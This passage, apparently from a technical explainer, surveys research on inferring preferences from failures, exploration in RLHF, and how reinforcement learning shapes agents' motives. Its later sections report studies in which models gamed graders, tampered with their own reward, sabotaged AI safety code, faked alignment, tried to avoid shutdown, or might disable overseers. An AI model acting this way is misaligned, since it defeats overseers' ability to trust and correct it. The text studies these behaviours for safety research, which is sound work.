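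More trips widen the disagreement. If the visitor goes to the library on three days and each trip counts as independent evidence, the first observer's odds in favour of the library rise from 19:1 to 6,859:1, while the second observer's odds in favour of the café rise from 4:1 to 64:1. The first observer treats the outcome as the goal, as hindsight relabelling does when a robot drops a cup.

### Failures with a label

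Failures are easier to use if someone has marked them as failures. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, look for a reward function whose policy resembles the successful demonstrations and differs from the failed ones. They add a second weight to each feature:

$$w^F_k=\frac{\mu_k-\tilde\mu^F_k}{\lambda}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is how often the feature occurs under the current policy, $\tilde\mu^F_k$ is how often it occurs in the failures, and $\lambda$ controls how much the failures count. If the failures average three collisions per trip, the current policy averages one, and $\lambda$ is 10, the extra weight on collisions is −0.2, so the next policy will avoid collisions more strongly. A feature that is equally common in both gets no extra weight, so a trip that failed in only one respect doesn't cancel everything learned from the successes.

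In a simulated test, a robot had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. The new method did better than standard inverse reinforcement learning even when the failed trips also headed for the target. The standard method learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle, while the new one assigned a low reward there.

Shiarlis and colleagues also used 47 recordings of a person steering a real robot politely around people. For safety, they staged the 59 failures in a simulator by deliberately running into people, following them or standing next to them. The information about preferences came from labelling these recordings as failures, since nobody in them was trying to be polite. The researchers had no true reward function to test against, so they fitted one to each set of recordings and treated it as the truth. The good results therefore don't show that people would like how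 the robot behaves.

*On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification* (Wu and Cao, 2025) presents a more recent method that also rewards an agent for behaving unlike recorded failures.

### Plans that run out of keys

Without labels, an observer can still learn from a failure by modelling how people plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a maze with three gems behind locked doors, where each key works only once. In one attempt, the agent picks up a key, walks past the door to the red gem and opens the first door on the way to the blue one. It needed to collect two other keys before opening that door, so it never gets the blue gem, but a person watching would still guess that it wanted that gem.

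The researchers' model assumes that an agent looks ahead only a limited way, walks to the most promising place it has found, and then plans again. For each possible goal $g$, the observer considers the plans $p$ that such an agent might make, including bad ones, and checks how well they fit the observed moves $o_{1:t}$:

$$P(g\mid o_{1:t})\propto P(g)\sum_p P(o_{1:t}\mid p)\,P(p\mid g)$$

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the model's guesses with those of eight people on ten attempts, six of them flawed or failed. The model's guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, versus 0.51 for a standard method that assumes good planning and random slips. In one attempt, the agent turned back to fetch a second key that it needed for the blue gem. The standard method still favoured the yellow gem because it treated the return trip as an accident.

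The model can agree with people and still be wrong about the goal. On a larger set of attempts, it ranked the correct gem first 74% of the time after seeing three-quarters of the moves. On attempts by five real people, the figure was 79%. When the agent gave up planning much sooner than the model assumed, the figure fell to 53%, compared with 33% for guessing. In every test, the observer had a list of 3 to 20 possible goals, which nobody has for human life in general.

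### Better than every demonstration

A ranking can replace both the labels and the model of planning. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX, which learns a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. If $\hat R(\tau)$ is the total reward the network assigns to demonstration $\tau$, its predicted probability that $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$ is

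$$P(\tau_i\prec\tau_j)=\frac{e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau_i)}+e^{\hat R(\tau_j)}}$$

If two demonstrations have total rewards of 2 and 3, the better one gets a probability of 73%, and training raises this probability. A reward of zero everywhere no longer fits, because it gives each demonstration in a pair a probability of 50%.

Suppose three clumsy robots walk 10, 20 and 30 metres, and longer walks rank higher. An agent that imitates the best robot will aim for 30 metres. A reward function that explains the ranking probably increases with distance, so an agent trained on it would earn more reward for walking 60.

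Brown and colleagues tested this on eight Atari games, with 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained agents. The table compares T-REX with a method that imitates the demonstrations.

| Game | Best demonstration | Imitation | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
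| Q*bert | 800 | 150 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 88 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, though this counts only the best of three training runs. A high score doesn't prove that the learned reward matches what the player wanted. In Q\*bert, the learned reward predicted the real score poorly, but the agent found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long, close games.

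The rankings for this test came from the true scores. Brown and colleagues also asked online workers to compare videos of the demonstrations. Depending on the game, the workers' rankings put 63% to 88% of pairs in the right order, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. In some simulated robot tasks, ranking a learning agent's attempts by when it made them worked about as well as using a true ranking. Ranking by time requires no judge, but it assumes that the learner is getting better at its task.

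### Choosing which answers to ask about

Developers of language models collect comparisons on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Usually both answers are ordinary samples from the language model, but it can also explore by showing people answers whose scores are uncertain.

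Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared ways of choosing such answers. Their reward model can produce many plausible scores for the same answer, and the spread shows how uncertain it is. Suppose it has two equally plausible sets of scores for four answers:

| Answer | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 0 |
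| D | 0 | 4 |

Infomax picks the pair whose winner is most uncertain. The probability that C beats D is 98% with the first set of scores and 2% with the second, so infomax picks C and D. The result would be very informative about both answers, but the model should never give either one. As in the example of the two doors, information is worthless if it can't change a decision. Double Thompson sampling instead draws one set of scores and takes the answer with the highest score, then draws more sets until a different answer scores highest. Here it picks A and B, and the result could change which answer the model gives.

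In their experiments, double Thompson sampling needed far fewer comparisons to reach high performance than ordinary sampling did, and it beat infomax. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) also uses a form of Thompson sampling to reduce the feedback needed.

The largest reported reduction in the number of choices needed comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on fewer than 20,000 choices, and it matched a version trained on 200,000 choices collected in advance. They project that their method would achieve with a million choices what the older method would with a billion, but they got this figure by extrapolating the older method's curve to 5,000 times as many choices as they had tested.

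Exploration accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The new method also updates both models after every batch of 64 choices, so the answers being compared improve during training. Earlier methods of this kind tended to collapse during training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal, much as weak rewards stabilized reasoning models trained on penalties.

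They also chose pairs by the infomax rule, which had done worse in the earlier study. It may have worked here because the answers came from a model that was already improving, so fewer of them were hopeless. In their example, the task is to say whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The method favors comparing "positive" with "Neutral" over comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment."

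Some informative comparisons are hard for people to judge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of comparing a very bad attempt with an irrelevant one. Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues could not measure this difficulty because both groups used a larger reward model instead of human raters. That model scored each answer and chose between them using the same formula as T-REX, so its errors were random in the way the learner assumed. People also make systematic errors, as visitors with the wrong floor plan would.

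### When nobody knows how people err

Could a system learn a person's preferences and typical mistakes at the same time, just by watching for long enough? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't without further assumptions. They divide a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The resulting policy is

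$$\pi=p(R)$$

Even if an observer already knows what a person would do in every situation, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour for any reward function. If a visitor always goes to the library, for example, she may want to go there and choose well, or want to avoid it and always choose badly. She may also want nothing and go there regardless, or find every action she takes rewarding in itself.

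Varied experience resolves the more familiar ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, in which different preferences explain the same behavior. If we know a visitor is competent, we can learn more about her preferences by closing the library and seeing where she goes next. This doesn't help when we don't know how competent she is, because each explanation of her behavior already accounts for what she would do if the library closed. A frown at the library door doesn't settle the matter either, since we would have to assume that frowning means disappointment.

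Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior isn't enough to identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such program also determines the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Explaining the policy as the behavior of someone who wants nothing adds almost nothing to that length. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also adds very little, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

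A believable explanation, by contrast, must specify each bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make the believable explanation longer than the absurd ones, but they don't prove this step. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the right explanation is short.

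They argue that several proposed ways to rule out the absurd explanations don't work. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't exclude them. Limiting the complexity of either the planner or the reward function fails because each absurd explanation makes one of the two trivial. Requiring the two to be about equally complex also fails, because an explanation can combine two absurd ones, using one in some situations and the other in the rest.

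Looking at how a person reaches a decision might work better. In the paper's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he looks so confident. The same action comes from a different calculation in each case. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

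The practical alternative is to add assumptions that observation can't supply. Shiarlis and colleagues assume the labels are correct, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assume a kind of limited planning, and Brown and colleagues assume the ranking is correct. But ranking is also a behaviour, and someone with the opposite preferences could produce the same ranking by putting everything in reverse order. Armstrong and Mindermann think a few modest assumptions may be enough to infer the rest from data. They see promise in a method that starts by assuming that mistakes are random, then adjusts its model of the planner to fit systematic errors.

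People constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. The toddlers in Meltzoff's study may have relied on such an assumption when they treated a slipping hand as a failed attempt.

An AI system that acts on its inferences can also change the behaviour it learns from. If a manipulative advertisement gets people to buy a product, a system that assumes people choose competently will infer that they wanted it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that such a system could even have an incentive to push people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. Even a correct inference does not guarantee that an agent will pursue what people want.

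## What exploration does to an agent's own values

Training shapes what an agent pursues by strengthening some of its tendencies, and reinforcement learning can directly strengthen only those the agent has acted on. Exploration can therefore change an agent's values as well as its knowledge.

### From a tried action to a disposition

Suppose again that the courier robot's reward counts only speed and that the quickest route crosses a flowerbed. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each sampled action becomes more or less probable in proportion to its reward. If the robot crosses with probability $\pi_a$, crossing earns $R_a$, and the average reward is $\bar R$, the expected change in the logit for crossing is

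$$\mathbb E[\Delta z_a]=\eta\,\pi_a\,(R_a-\bar R)$$

Suppose crossing earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.5 and $\eta$ is 1. A robot that crosses on a tenth of its trips gets an expected push of 0.05 per trip. A robot that crosses on one trip in 10,000 gets 0.00005, and has about a 10% chance of crossing even once in a thousand trips. If it never crosses, the network never gets a reward for crossing, though rewards for similar actions may still make crossing more likely.

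*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many language models never learn certain kinds of cheating that training would have rewarded, because they never try them. The hot stove effect can also help developers, since a model that tries a cheat early and gets caught may then avoid a subtler version that would have worked.

An agent can fail to learn good behaviour in the same way. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes training environments in which an agent works on a task with no user to return to. If it stops and reports that it is stuck, nobody answers and it gets no reward. Because only persistence can be rewarded, after many such environments the agent may learn never to stop, and to look for flaws in the grading when honest work fails.

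The same action can also come from different motives. The robot might cross the flowerbed because it heads straight for its target, because it wants to save time, or because it wants a high score. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (Riché, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent in training explores motives as well as actions, and that safety researchers have paid too little attention to the motives. Rewarding an action does little to specify which motive should produce it, so developers may be able to influence the motive without reducing the agent's reward.

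*The behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of motive that would all earn the highest reward. An agent might want reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. It might want something else in the long run, such as power, and earn reward so that developers will deploy it. Or it might have several narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing users, that together produce high reward in training. These agents would behave alike during training, but *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* notes that they could behave very differently afterwards. The second might disable its overseers once it could get away with it, while the third would probably have no plan for such an unfamiliar situation.

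### Is reward the target?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that trained agents do not, in general, optimize reward, although people often describe reinforcement learning as building agents that want it. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses to get the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward.

Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot's network led to the action. The network is probably processing rubbish, bins and arm movements at that moment, so the reward strengthens that processing. If the room has blue walls, they also coincide with every reward, but few people would expect the robot to end up wanting blue walls. Turner asks why, then, it should end up wanting button presses.

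Proofs that some algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward assume that the agent tries everything often enough, which real agents don't do. A person who did would be bound to discover the most rewarding drug and then pursue it, even if it were on the other side of the world. And a robot clever enough to understand the button might refuse to press it because it sees that doing so would make it stop caring about rubbish.

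An agent that training selected for high reward does not necessarily want reward. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people want many other things more.

Turner's argument applies to algorithms that strengthen or weaken what a policy already does. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. For example, an agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward optimizes that prediction, regardless of what it thought about earlier in training.

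Another objection is that a habit of exploring might eventually lead an agent to try the button. Trying new things in case they turn out well would be rewarded in many environments, so training should strengthen the habit. But the habit could also become more selective. Many people are curious about mathematics and have no wish to find out what a life of crime is like, perhaps because they have learned to avoid experiments that would change them for the worse.

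Language models pose the most serious difficulty for Turner's argument. He imagined a robot that starts with no idea of reward, but a language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. So even in its first attempts it can reason about how to get a high reward, and training can strengthen that reasoning if it works. If the model trains on many different tasks, the goal of scoring well is also useful in all of them, unlike a narrower goal such as keeping rooms tidy. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought, though he still doesn't expect it to become a model's main aim without deliberate encouragement.

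He also distinguishes wanting reward from specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the literal instructions for a task in a way nobody intended, such as by writing a program that passes its tests without doing its job. Language models often do this, but it doesn't show that they care about the reward signal.

Tampering with the reward signal would be stronger evidence. Anthropic's *Reward tampering* describes a model that was trained on milder kinds of specification gaming and then given the chance to change its own reward function. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), which is rare, as Turner would predict. But a model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 trials, so the training on milder gaming made a difference.

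### Rewarded for cheating

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by Anthropic researchers in November 2025, examines how far a disposition can spread beyond the rewarded action. The paper uses "reward hacking" to mean getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded.

Researchers told a pretrained model about ways to exploit the grading of programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming environments from Anthropic's production training that were open to these exploits. The reward depended on automatic checks, and the model learned to pass them without solving the problem.

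The misbehaviour then spread to situations where there were no checks to exploit, and it took forms that had never earned any reward. The model reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in about 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training based on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

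The researchers used documents to plant knowledge of the exploits, which speeds up the experiment because the model doesn't have to discover them. But the documents could also affect what the model learns from cheating, for instance if they describe the exploits as something badly behaved systems do.

Similar effects have appeared in models that only imitated examples. Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, trained language models to imitate harmless tricks for pleasing a grader on low-stakes tasks. The models went on to use new tricks, and some tried to avoid being shut down. Taylor and colleagues call these results preliminary because the tasks and the training method were unrealistic.

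Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (June 2026) casts doubt on how general the effect is. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, in varied programming environments with exploitable grading. Both models learned to cheat reliably, and they also cheated in new environments with a different structure. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Both models also sought reward more often than they had before training, which supports Turner's critics. But neither showed the severe misbehaviour seen in the Anthropic study.

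Researchers who rebuilt Anthropic's two setups with open models, including the planted documents and prompts, did find some of it. So what a model already knows about cheating may matter as much as the reward. But the models and environments also differed between these studies, and a fair test would vary only the planted knowledge.

All the studies agree that rewarded cheating leads to more cheating. They disagree about whether it also leads to malice.

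### Permission to cheat

Anthropic's researchers found that the effect depended heavily on how they presented the exploits. In a technique called inoculation prompting, they told the model in the training prompt that exploiting the grading was acceptable. The model still exploited it almost every time, but its misbehaviour in other situations fell by 75% to 90%.

A toy calculation shows how permission could have this effect. Suppose a model follows one of two motives in each attempt. In 90% of attempts it does as it is told, and in the other 10% it does whatever passes the checks. Without permission, the obedient motive solves the problem honestly and earns 0.6 on average, while the other motive cheats and earns 1. The average is 0.64. With $\eta=1$, the formula for the flowerbed gives

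$$0.9\times(0.6-0.64)=-0.036,\qquad 0.1\times(1-0.64)=+0.036$$

Each update therefore weakens obedience and strengthens the motive to pass by any means. When the model has permission to use the exploit, obedience also leads it to do so. Both motives then earn a reward of 1, which equals the average, so the update changes neither. The model still learns the exploit, but it can earn the reward without becoming disobedient. Real networks don't divide this neatly into motives, but *The behavioral selection model* gives much the same reason for expecting the method to help.

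Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied the method in imitation learning, where they could choose exactly what the model copied. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. Normally the model learned both. When they began every training example with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" and removed that instruction after training, the model answered in English but still often in capitals.

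They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. If the instruction raised a Spanish word's probability from 1% to 95%, the ordinary imitation loss's push on that word's logit would drop from 0.99 to 0.05.

The training prompt has to describe the unwanted trait. In one test, models learned to write insecure code, which usually makes them behave badly in unrelated conversations too. Telling the models during training that their code often contains subtle errors reduced this wider misbehaviour, but an almost identical prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

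Tan and colleagues also found that training on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, led to some misbehaviour. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" again reduced it. They think the model treats odd answers as a sign of ill intent and changes its general character to match, unless the prompt already explains the answers. If so, a model may infer what kind of agent it is from what training has made it do.

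After training with this method, some prompts can still bring out the unwanted behaviour. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, the wider misbehaviour returned under some later prompts, including "You write insecure code", which doesn't ask for malice. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) examined two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. Prompts tended to revive a behaviour more strongly when they put the network in an internal state similar to its state during training, even if the wording was different. This is a correlation, so the similar state may not be the cause.

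In separate experiments on the method, Anthropic found it hard to predict which prompts would work, and longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

Developers can also try to penalize cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared penalties with inoculation on a small Qwen model, in a programming task with flawed grading and in medical conversations that partly rewarded flattery. The best methods performed about as well as training in an environment without the flaw. But a penalty applies only to detected cheating. A subtle exploit that goes undetected still earns the reward and, by the flowerbed formula, becomes more common.

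### Toxic text that made a model easier to correct

Exposure to bad conduct can also have the opposite effect. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models become easier to correct when pretrained on more abusive text. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and varied the amount of added text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, from 0% to 25% of the data.

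They expected the extra examples to give toxicity a more distinct representation inside the network. A network often represents a concept as a direction in its internal state, and when it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is

$$\mathcal E_i=\max_{j\neq i}|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

If a developer shifts the model's internal state 10 units away from toxicity, an entanglement of 0.8 means that some other concept also moves by 8 units, perhaps one that the model needs for ordinary language. With an entanglement of 0.3, no other concept moves by more than 3 units. Li and colleagues found that a rare feature in a tiny network with 12 features and four dimensions became less entangled as they added examples of it.

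In the larger models, the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of individual attention heads, which are small parts of the network. The classifiers were on average about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% toxic data than in the one trained on clean data. The difference was larger among the heads with the most accurate classifiers, which a developer would use to change the model's behaviour.

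The next table compares the clean model with one trained on 10% toxic data. Steering shifts the activity of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model writes. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). A lower loss means the model predicts ordinary text better.

| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RTP, clean | RTP, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
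|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Imitation of good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
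| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the model trained on toxic data was more toxic than the clean model, as one would expect if it imitates its data. With any of the corrections, it was less toxic than the clean model. Under steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% toxic data and rose beyond that, but stayed below the clean model's.

Stronger steering damaged the toxic-data model's language more than the clean model's, so comparing them at equal strength makes the toxic-data model look better than it should. Medium steering of the toxic-data model and strong steering of the clean one raised the loss to about the same level (2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the toxic-data model scored far better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) and slightly worse on RTP (14.3 against 13.3). The comparison for preference optimization has less of this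 problem because the losses hardly differ.

Training on toxic text did not by itself protect the model. Li and colleagues also attacked both models with prompts designed to produce harmful answers. Without steering, the attacks succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% of the time against the model trained partly on toxic text. Strong steering lowered those rates to 46% and 38.5%.

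This model learned to recognise bad conduct, whereas Anthropic's model was rewarded for it. In pretraining, the network had to distinguish toxic posts from other kinds of text to predict them. That made toxic output more common by default, but it also gave developers a distinct representation of toxicity to act on. In the reinforcement learning, Anthropic's model itself cheated, and each success strengthened whatever had led it to cheat.

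Inoculation falls somewhere between the two. The model still gets rewarded for cheating, but the prompt marks cheating as allowed in that situation. Similarly, labeling a failed trip lets an imitator learn from it without copying it everywhere.

The two studies differ in too many ways to show that reward alone is responsible. One used small models and abusive language, while the other used a much more capable model and programming tasks. Li and colleagues also didn't test whether their model misbehaved as an agent. A controlled experiment would give one model records of the exploits to read, and would reward another model for using the exploits.

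### Must a capable agent be curious?

Curiosity seems to be the disposition an agent is most likely to acquire from exploring. Some people hope that curiosity would make a very capable AI system friendly, since a curious system might want to keep people around to study. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks this hope conflates three things: behaving as a curious person would, having a drive that produces such behaviour, and valuing discovery for its own sake. A capable agent needs to behave as a curious person would, but Soares denies that it must therefore value discovery for its own sake.

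*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the fuller argument. An agent can calculate the value of information, as in the example of the two doors, and investigate only when it expects the answer to be useful. People's sense of which oddities deserve a look comes from past successes, and an agent could learn the same pattern. It could decide to check strange noises always and strange patches of soil when that takes little effort. This is a reply to the objection that useful discoveries often come from looking into things for no reason, such as an odd patch of soil that turns out to hide treasure.

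Such an agent would have no reason to give itself a love of discovery, just as a chess player doesn't play better for being fond of pawns, and may play worse. Unlike an agent that loved discovery, it would stop exploring once there was nothing useful left to find. In one of the site's examples, a superintelligence that wants the tastiest possible cheesecake, and doesn't care about novelty, uses a whole galaxy to try recipes, then makes the best one forever. According to the site, however, language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people have.

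Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, agrees that a mature system could seek information purely as a means to its other goals, as people do when they force themselves through a boring book for what they need from it. But he thinks such a system will need a curiosity reward early in training, when it can't yet judge what is worth finding out. This reward is simple to program, researchers already use it in games like Montezuma's Revenge, and even simple animals seem to have something like it. Byrnes expects developers to write it into the reward function because he thinks training in complex environments will fail without it.

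He thinks this makes alignment harder. A system that cared only about a man's welfare would pull him out of a burning house, but one that was also curious might hesitate to see how people behave when they are on fire.

Others expect AI agents to develop a curiosity drive even if nobody tries to include one. A superintelligence could work out every useful experiment by reasoning, but an agent has to become superintelligent first, and a drive to explore improves its skills and world model along the way. By the time it could replace the drive with calculation, it might want to keep the drive. Some even think that curiosity and a drive to keep one's options open are nearly unavoidable in complex environments, where a task's own rewards are too rare to learn from alone. They add that these drives would be unsafe without other drives to restrain them.

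The Atari results only partly support Byrnes, since a curiosity bonus helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge but not in most other games. A language model also starts out knowing a lot about what is worth trying, so it may need a curiosity drive less than an agent that starts with no knowledge.

Turner's argument also applies when developers reward curiosity. A bonus for new screens strengthens whatever led the agent to them, which might be a general taste for novelty or a habit of opening doors. To find out which, researchers could remove the bonus, put the trained agent in a setting unlike those it trained in, and let it choose between finishing its task and seeing something new but irrelevant to the task. An agent that valued discovery would give up some of its task to see the new thing, while one with the habit would look for doors.

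Byrnes thinks it might be possible to turn the drive off once a system is intelligent enough to see for itself when exploring is worthwhile. But if training has already made the drive into a value, removing the bonus won't remove the value. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he considers whether developers should stop updating a system's desires at some point, but he doesn't offer a solution. If they stop too soon, the desires may reflect only the accidents of early experience, but if they continue too long, the desires may come to match the reward function so closely that they include its flaws.

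## Exploration that cannot be undone

Almost every agent described so far could start again after a failure. An Atari game restarts, a simulated robot returns to its starting position, and an infant can get up because a fall at that size does little harm. In the example of two doors, a visitor who found a disappointing door lost only one visit. If the uncertain door had locked behind the visitor, choosing it would have earned an average of 3 per visit, compared with 5 for the safe door, however many visits remained. Having more visits left usually makes exploring more worthwhile, but with a locking door it increases the expected loss.

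### Traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes the simplest case. An agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action $a$. If it ever takes action $b$, it moves permanently to a trap state, where every action earns 0. In a second environment, $a$ and $b$ have the opposite effects. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking the trap, so no algorithm can do well in both.

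Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake. Some assume that the environment is ergodic, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others divide the agent's experience into episodes and return it to the start after each one, as Jin and colleagues did for their guarantee about exploring without a reward. Kosoy notes that algorithms with a random exploration phase, designed to do well under such assumptions, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

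### Why trying everything ends badly

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens without these assumptions. They studied agents that meet a standard called strong asymptotic optimality. Let $h_{<t}$ be everything that has happened before step $t$, and let $V^*_\nu$ be the value of the best possible policy in environment $\nu$. An agent with policy $\pi$ meets the standard if, with probability 1,

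$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\bigr]=0$$

in every environment that a computer program could describe. The agent may take as long as it likes to learn, but in the end it must act as well as possible.

This standard is lenient in one respect, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current position. If the courier robot lies broken at the bottom of a stairwell, no policy could get any reward from there. The courier gets none either, so the gap is zero and the courier counts as optimal.

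The proof needs one assumption about the real environment, which is that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. An agent that had already found such a paradise could stop exploring. (The three most prominent agents known to meet the standard, or a weaker version of it, run into trouble even without this assumption.)

Suppose the courier has pressed an unmarked button 50 times, nothing has happened, and it never presses the button again. Its experience is equally consistent with the real building and with one where the 51st press brings maximal reward forever. In the second building, the courier would fall short of the best policy by a fixed margin every time it passed the button. It would then fail the standard, which covers every building a program could describe. So it has to press a 51st time, and by the same argument a 52nd. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent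 must repeat, infinitely often, every sequence of actions a program could specify, in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring.

Some of those sequences lead into the stairwell. If each attempt has at least a probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the courier, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows. The courier can avoid this only if, after some point, it never again gets a recognisable opportunity with even a small fixed chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but a robot that can move around a building could become incapacitated only by losing most of its abilities. They point out that even a pen gives a person a way to destroy themselves.

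The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster happens, and it applies only to agents that don't rule out any computable world in advance. As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. By not trying, he gave up asymptotic optimality, as any sensible agent presumably would. It is harder to determine how much else an agent gives up with it.

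### The arithmetic of survival

Let $p_t$ be the chance that step $t$ ruins an agent that has survived until then. Its chance of surviving $T$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-p_t)$$

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the agent tries to maximize its chance of avoiding catastrophe over all steps, which is the product of its chances at each step. An agent with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000.

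A 0.1% risk of ruin accumulates over repeated actions only if each action carries a new risk. If a switch has a 0.1% chance of being deadly and always works the same way, an agent that survives flipping it once can safely keep flipping it. An agent that tries a thousand different switches, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being deadly, has a 63% chance of ruin.

If each step $t$ has a probability $p_t<1$ of being fatal, an agent has some chance of surviving forever exactly when the sum $p_1+p_2+\dots$ is finite. Any constant risk, however small, makes the sum infinite, so the agent has to take risks less and less often, cutting back fast enough to keep the sum finite.

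For example, suppose an agent that hasn't yet opened an unmarked door opens it at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. The chance that the door is still shut after $T$ steps is $1/(T+1)$, or about 0.1% after 1,000 steps, and every such agent eventually opens it. If the probability is $1/(t+1)^2$ instead, the chance that the door is still shut never falls below one half. Half of these more cautious agents never open the door, so they survive if there is an open stairwell behind it, but they also miss anything valuable there.

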